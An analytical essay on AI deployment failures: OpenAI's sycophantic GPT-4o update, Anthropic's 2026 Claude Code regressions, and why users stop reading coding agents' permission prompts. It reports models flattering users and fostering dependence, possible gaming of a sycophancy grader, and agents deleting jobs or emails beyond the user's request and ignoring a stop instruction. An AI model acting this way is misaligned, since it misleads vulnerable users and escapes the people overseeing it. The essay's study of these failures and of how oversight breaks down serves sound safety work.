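An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer about a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

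*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the common view that training on people's preferences is the main source of sycophancy. In nine comparisons, models were on average about as sycophantic before that stage of training as after it. This finding doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation, because an average over other models cannot show what an unusual mix of signals did to one update. But it suggests that a company could remove the thumbs signal and still have a fairly sycophantic model.

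### The decision to launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the company considered the rate of return an important measure of success.

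The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said that it felt off. OpenAI said that some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can overrule a vague unease more easily than a named fault.

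OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without a sycophancy score, OpenAI's managers had to choose between the model's good scores and the opinion of a few testers. They launched because the users in the trial had liked the model, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

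In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that odd models are common and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

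How much weight the testers' concern deserved depends on how often their past concerns had proved right. If they had felt uneasy about every second update and most of those had turned out fine, one more objection would mean little. OpenAI has not published that record, but it could have delayed the launch briefly instead of launching at once or cancelling the update on a hunch. Like Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch, the testers had no figures to support their concern, but in their case a short delay could have produced some. They could have written 100 prompts containing bad ideas or false beliefs and compared how often the old and new versions agreed with them.

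### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) records that by Saturday the chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

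Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI made a first correction by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains over earlier versions in maths, science and coding.

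### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will tend to do better on ratings, preferences and repeat use. Suppose users prefer the new version in 54% of 1,000 comparisons. The 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so the company can be fairly sure the preference is real. With 100,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points and the company can be almost certain that users prefer the new version, but it still doesn't know whether its advice is good.

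*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made people less inclined to act for others' benefit. Yet participants rated those answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. All three reactions would have counted in the model's favour in an A/B test scored on approval.

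An update that wins such a test can even be more likely to be faulty than one that hasn't been tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that one update in five is sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B test, compared with 60% of sound ones. Out of 100 updates, 18 sycophantic and 48 sound ones would win, so 27% of the winners would be sycophantic, compared with 20% of all updates. The share rises whenever users tend to prefer the faulty version.

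The full release exposed the problem within two days. A bigger trial might have done so too, but the release also produced a different kind of evidence, because people posted ChatGPT's answers and described what was wrong with them. A small group of testers could have provided such descriptions if OpenAI had asked them for comments as well as ratings. OpenAI could also have kept the A/B test and scored a random sample of the answers for sycophancy, as it did a few months later.

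### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes run an "alpha" trial in which volunteers give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

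OpenAI did build the tests, and its safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), includes sycophancy scores from fixed conversations resembling real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

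Those are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may just have learned to score well with the grader. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the concern that such training will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. The live results are some evidence that the improvement reached real conversations, but they would not settle that concern if the same kind of grader scored them.

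When OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints, it announced that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy, according to a user's post quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. So the company was still testing for sycophancy after launch. It has published less since then. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, a research lead said in May 2026 that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant improved on sycophancy, but gave no figure. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no sycophancy test, though OpenAI may still run one privately.

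The same report shows how hard it is to judge the promise about blocking launches. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's safety policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments, so it launched the model and said it would investigate why the results differed. This time, it disclosed the conflict, and its live experiments checked for harmful answers as well as user approval. But if few conversations concern self-harm, a live test needs to be very large to rule out an increase.

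OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. In June 2025, it listed known limitations for a voice update and announced the rollback of an o4-mini version released less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring found more flagged content. Many later notes briefly describe better style and tone and list no limitations. The notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha trial.

Evidence on the wider industry is also mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, and every model gave users more reasons for the choice they already favoured than against it. It found no trend over time. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that found sycophancy was one of only three known weaknesses of language models that had got worse. The two studies may be measuring different things, but neither suggests that sycophancy has gone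 away.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers after an outcry. OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some business customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

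The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that gives a further reason for retiring GPT-4o. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against OpenAI's decisions, and one user said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account suggests that the model's warmth was not purely harmful, but the petitions are poor evidence that it was safe, because a model that encourages dependence will also have loyal users.

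OpenAI also still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Learning by release

OpenAI argues in its defence that tests before launch can't catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. It had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. OpenAI made its first correction three days after the release began, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years. A company that runs one central model can correct it for everybody at once.

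This is a good argument for monitoring models after launch, but a weaker one for releasing this update. Sycophancy was a known risk, and the company's own testers had noticed something wrong. Releasing a model to discover its faults also works best when users dislike those faults. People who found the flattery absurd complained at once, but anyone who believed the praise would have had no reason to report it.

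OpenAI was slower to find the harm to those people. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count covers more than the few days when HH was live, and it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the crises.

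OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure can't establish a cause either, because some users would have been ill anyway, but it does show how many vulnerable people a change in tone can reach. For an October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

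The lawsuits against OpenAI make stronger but unproven claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued for wrongful death that August. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the release of HH. By February 2026 a California judge had ruled that 13 cases involving suicides, breakdowns and other harm should be consolidated. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed suits alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the attorneys general cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

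OpenAI could have learned from real use without exposing everybody to the update within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A release to 1% of them would have reached five million people, and OpenAI could have paused there until it had written the missing test.

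## Six weeks of unnoticed faults in Claude Code

OpenAI's faulty update was a new version of its model, but Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, got worse in March and April 2026 without any change to the models inside it. Users soon complained, but Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems. The company eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made to the product. By the company's dates, at least one of these changes was making Claude Code worse on about 41 days between 4 March and 20 April.

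### The parts around the model

Claude Code works in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. A program around the language model prepares each request. It sets how much effort the model should put into reasoning, adds the system prompt and selects which parts of the earlier conversation to send back. The model has no information about the session beyond what the program sends.

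Engineers can change any of these after the model has passed its tests. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) did not have these problems that spring.

### Less reasoning by default

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

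Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company therefore knew about the loss of intelligence and thought the faster responses were worth it. A message in the product explained the change, and Anthropic's *Changelog* called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

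Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. One programmer, replying on Hacker News to Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that they had learned of the new default only after their results "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day's work because of it.

In its account, Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April. But according to the release notes for that day, high effort returned only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used an API key or a cloud platform. Pro and Max subscribers using the 4.6 models got it back in the week of 20 April, according to a later release summary from Anthropic. The lower setting therefore lasted about seven weeks for Max subscribers instead of five.

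### A session that lost its reasons

Anthropic caches recently processed text so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation with every message. It clears this text after a period of inactivity, which makes the first message after a long break slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported Cherny's extreme example of a session holding 900,000 tokens (units of text), in which that one message could use a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

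On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to use fewer tokens when a user returned to an idle session. If the session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once and then carry on as before. Because of a bug, it deleted the older reasoning again at every later turn. Claude went on editing files and running commands, with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, so the change probably wasted tokens. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users' allowances ran out early.

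The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but many programmers use them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary on the company's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

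### An instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, wrote more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, which are steps such as opening a file or running a test. The line also limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers investigating the earlier complaints then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they removed the instruction on 20 April. A team that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a 3% drop by chance, but the drop in both models makes chance less likely, and deleting a line is an easy precaution.

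The line may not have shortened output much either. Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code at the end of March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis* (Medina) reports that the same word limits had cut output by about 1.2% in the staff version. The reduction on Opus 4.7 could have been larger, since that model was wordier.

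### How an average hides a fault

Suppose Claude Code completes 80% of its tasks, and a bug lowers this to 60% in 5% of sessions. The overall success rate becomes

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 79%.

People in the affected sessions see twice as many failures, but the company's average falls by only one point. The table shows how many sessions the company would have to score before the change, and again after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

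| Share of sessions affected | Overall success rate | Sessions to score before, and again after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.84% | about 980,000 |
| 5% | 79% | about 26,000 |
| 16% | 76.8% | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 60% | about 80 |

The last row also assumes that the company already knows to test idle sessions. If it scored only sessions that had been idle for an hour, 80 from before the change and 80 from after would usually be enough to reveal the bug. If every test began with a fresh session, no number of tests would reveal it.

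Complaints are diluted in the same way. If 1% of normal sessions and 3% of faulty ones lead to a complaint, a fault in 5% of sessions raises total complaints by only 10%. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. In April Cherny asked a critic to report the next example through the product's bug command, so that the team could check whether the problem was real or the behaviour was "within variance".

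The three faults also affected different groups at different times, which made the product look generally inconsistent. Anthropic was making other changes too. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, Anthropic shortened the cache's lifetime for some requests on 6 March. On 26 March, the day it released the memory bug, it announced that subscribers would reach their session limits faster at busy times. A user who ran out of allowance the next day could have blamed any of these changes.

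Some of the public evidence was poor. In April a benchmark called BridgeBench appeared to show that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. An outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks that both runs included, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. An engineer at Anthropic who checked only the most widely shared claim would have had good reason to dismiss it.

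### Staff had a different product

Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. An unrelated, internal-only experiment with message queues made the memory bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the customers' version.

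The brevity instruction fits this explanation less well. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), another analysis of the leaked code, found that the staff version already contained the limits of 25 and 100 words when the customers' version only had an instruction to be "extra concise". Staff had therefore worked under the limits for at least two weeks before customers got them, and had not noticed enough harm to stop the release.

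A loss of that size is very hard for one user to notice. Someone who gives Claude 100 tasks a week and usually sees 20 failures would see 23 after a three-point drop. The staff version also placed the limits among different instructions, and Anthropic said that the line reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Putting more employees on the public version would help catch faults like the memory bug, but to detect a small loss of quality, the company needs a test with many tasks.

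### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic had similar problems half a year earlier. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers and software that run its models. These faults affected the API as well as Claude Code.

From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. If each misrouted request had been as damaging as the bug in the example above, the average would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points at the peak.

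On 25 August, a wrong setting made some models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write code with obvious errors. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The fault could make a model drop the most likely word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

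Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which gave people another reason to doubt them.

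### Would the promised remedies have worked?

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

The better evaluations may have helped in 2026, since Anthropic could immediately confirm that the API and the software running the models were sound. But tests at that level could not reveal faults in the program around the model.

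Continuous tests of the finished product at its default settings would have shown the effect of medium effort, which the company had already measured and accepted. They would have exposed the memory bug only if some test sessions had sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. They would have caught the brevity instruction only if they had included the kind of task it harmed, with enough attempts to detect a 3% drop.

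Better tools for analyzing users' reports would have had the best chance of finding the memory bug early. An engineer who could compare complaints with how long each session had been idle might have seen the pattern within days. In its 2026 account, Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible, but it does not mention any such tool.

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic made new promises. More of its staff would use the public version, and it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. It would release changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with a waiting period. A gradual release would allow an A/B test like OpenAI's, but the overall result would still understate the effect of a fault that occurs only in idle sessions, so someone would need to compare those sessions separately.

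Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

Three months later, two members of the Claude Code team described their current practice in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A code owner now had to approve any change to the system prompt, which made one person responsible for it. Cat Wu said the team did not have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improved results, although it kept adding tests based on users' complaints. Staff still received new features first. The team had also cut the prompt by 80% for its newest models, a far larger edit than the one-line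 change that had caused trouble in April.

Default settings also keep changing. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as that model's default effort on the developer platform. Medium effort may be adequate on a newer model, but a customer who upgrades would have to test it to know.

### What users were told

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She concluded that Claude had stopped reading widely before making changes and now tended to edit straight away. She called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

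Cherny thanked her for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He said Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users in February, which could make it look in her files as if Claude was reasoning less. This is a fair objection to her estimates of reasoning depth, but it hardly affects her counts of the files Claude read and edited. He agreed that she had probably been affected by the lower default effort and by a February switch to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason.

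Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three faults that Anthropic later named, so Anthropic's account may be incomplete. Cherny also found evidence of a further problem in five transcripts from a user. He wrote that the sessions had run at high effort throughout, and that Claude had made things up on turns where it had not reasoned at all. He suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause. Anthropic did not discuss this problem in its account of the three faults.

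When people claimed that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code, Cherny replied "This is false" and pointed out that the company had announced the lower default. That announcement did not cover the memory bug. Some users said that Anthropic had "gaslit" them. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April.

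LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes two outside software executives on the delay. Kris Kang of JetBrains said developers who are not told about a change have to guess whether the problem lies in their own code, their prompt, the model or the tools. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre wanted companies to acknowledge an investigation before they know the cause. Anthropic had done so in September 2025, when it reported on its status page that it was looking into degraded quality (*Model output quality*, 2025).

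Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company said that it never lowers quality to manage demand, but acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. All three changes were meant to reduce how much text the models had to process or write, which would have saved Anthropic money and users time. Public evidence cannot show whether saving money or saving time mattered more. Either way, the company was under pressure to run the product faster and more cheaply, and quality suffered.

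### From poor code to dangerous behaviour

The faults lowered the quality of Claude Code's work, but neither Anthropic nor the critics described here reported that they had led it to do something dangerous. Poor code can still be insecure. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, and he feared that beginners would not catch the defects. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two earlier Claude models had scored 51% and 50%, so those tests do not show that the spring's faults made the code less secure.

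Safety failures may be much harder to detect because they can be far rarer. Suppose a change doubles the rate of some dangerous action from one session in 10,000 to two. Even if the change affects every user, a company would need to check about 235,000 sessions from before it and as many from after it to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase. Users also have good reason to report code that doesn't work, but little reason to report dangerous help they asked for.

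Some dangerous actions are easier to recognise than poor code, though. A program can search the logs for a command that deletes a database, and engineers can investigate each case without waiting for an average to change. This only works for actions that somebody has thought to search for.

Testing the model before release would not cover a failure caused by the program around it. In a hypothetical case, Claude works out that a database is in live use and decides to leave it alone. The programmer goes to lunch, and when the session resumes, the memory bug deletes that reasoning. Claude might then alter the database, even if it had passed every safety test with its reasoning intact.

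Anthropic learned of the faults largely because programmers were watching Claude Code work. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can stay hidden for several tasks in an automated process. Wu said that by July 2026, an agent working from the team's chat channels was producing 65% of the code changes in Anthropic's product engineering, often without anyone starting each task by hand.

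## Permission prompts in coding agents, where reviewers stopped reading

Claude Code is a coding agent, which writes software by acting on its user's computer one step at a time. It can also do damage without malfunctioning, because a command it runs can do almost anything the user could, such as delete a folder, send files to an outside server or alter a database that customers depend on.

Models sometimes misjudge what the user wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs running on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

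In manual mode, Claude Code can read a project's files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can allow the request, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask about such commands again. The program enforces this pause, so the pause doesn't depend on the model following instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told a different agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

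A permission prompt is both monitoring and access control, because it shows a person what the agent is about to do and blocks the action until that person agrees. Neither works if the person doesn't read the prompt.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of whether people read the prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

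The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, a second language model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
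| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the checker. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. Fatigue or habit would explain this, but the late group may also have contained more careless people from the start, because testers who click through without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic's article does not say how the vendor chose when to make each swap, so this possibility can't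 be ruled out.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, which it takes as a sign of approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. In the experiment, the researchers could distinguish careful reviewers from inattentive ones because they knew which command was dangerous.

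Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are willing to refuse the agent when a question holds their attention. But even a reviewer who read everything with equal care would reject more plans than commands, because a plan can be unsatisfactory in many harmless ways.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they often approve requests carelessly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing having three hours to deliver a piece of work.

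Far more people said in the survey that they read carefully than caught the command in Anthropic's experiment. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the gap may not mean anyone exaggerated. It still suggests that a company shouldn't judge its reviewers' attention by asking them.

Reading the prompt may not be enough either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file, and the prompt doesn't show that code. This doesn't excuse the testers, whose command was clearly dangerous, but even attentive users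 will miss some dangerous requests.

### How users widen the agent's permissions

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing permission for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If both figures are shares of all command-line users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a standing permission had given the agent almost unlimited access.

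The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

Users have an understandable reason to do this. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of a tool meant to save time. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers hated the prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous for the company to allow. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineer started building his own automatic approver, which approved the routine 90% of requests and sent sensitive ones to a colleague.

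*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and counts weak user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had gone through without a permission prompt. The collection leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is, but it does confirm that the risk is real.

Falling attention and wider permissions multiply each other's effect:

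share of dangerous commands stopped = share that still cause a prompt × share of those that the user refuses.

Suppose a new user gets a prompt for every dangerous command and refuses 17 out of 100, the early rate in the experiment. If standing permissions cover half of dangerous commands a few months later and the user refuses only 5% of the rest, the user stops two or three out of 100.

Fewer prompts could plausibly make the remaining ones easier to read, which would be a good reason to let an agent run harmless commands freely. But even if attention recovered completely in this example, the user would still stop only eight or nine of 100 dangerous commands. To get back to 17, they would have to refuse 34% of the dangerous requests they saw, twice the original rate. Cutting prompts helps most when the standing permissions cover only safe commands, unlike a rule that allows every Python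 program.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1940s, when the British researcher Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

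Unlike the signals on Mackworth's dial, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. It is closer to an X-ray in a pile of X-rays, a kind of task that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares with the older vigilance experiments. In such tasks, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them.

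Later work has repeatedly found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes a consistent earlier finding that people searching for rare targets can still tell them apart from everything else, but want more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners are affected much as novices are.

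Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed targets more to inattention than to a high threshold for reporting a target. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a clearer warning might help someone whose threshold is too high but won't help someone whose mind is wandering.

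Caruso and colleagues also point out that the effect tends to be stronger when people learn after each answer whether they were right. A programmer who approves a prompt gets misleading feedback, because the agent carries on and nothing visibly breaks, so the approval seems correct even when it wasn't.

A different group did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because the unwanted actions were less rare. Yan asked people with no professional software background to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The unwanted actions were common, the prompts described them in plain language, and the participants had nothing else to do, whereas a programmer in the middle of a task usually has none of these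 advantages.

Reviewers with competing work are more prone to what psychologists call automation complacency, the tendency to check an automatic system too little when it is usually right. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears mainly when people have other tasks to do. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

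Uber's self-driving unit had both problems in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone until about one second before the impact.

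Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two operators in each car. It then removed the second, and it rarely checked recordings to see whether the remaining operators were watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. As with the permission prompts, people stopped paying attention after the organisation had reduced its safeguards against inattention. Uber later went back to two operators.

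### How much the experiment proves

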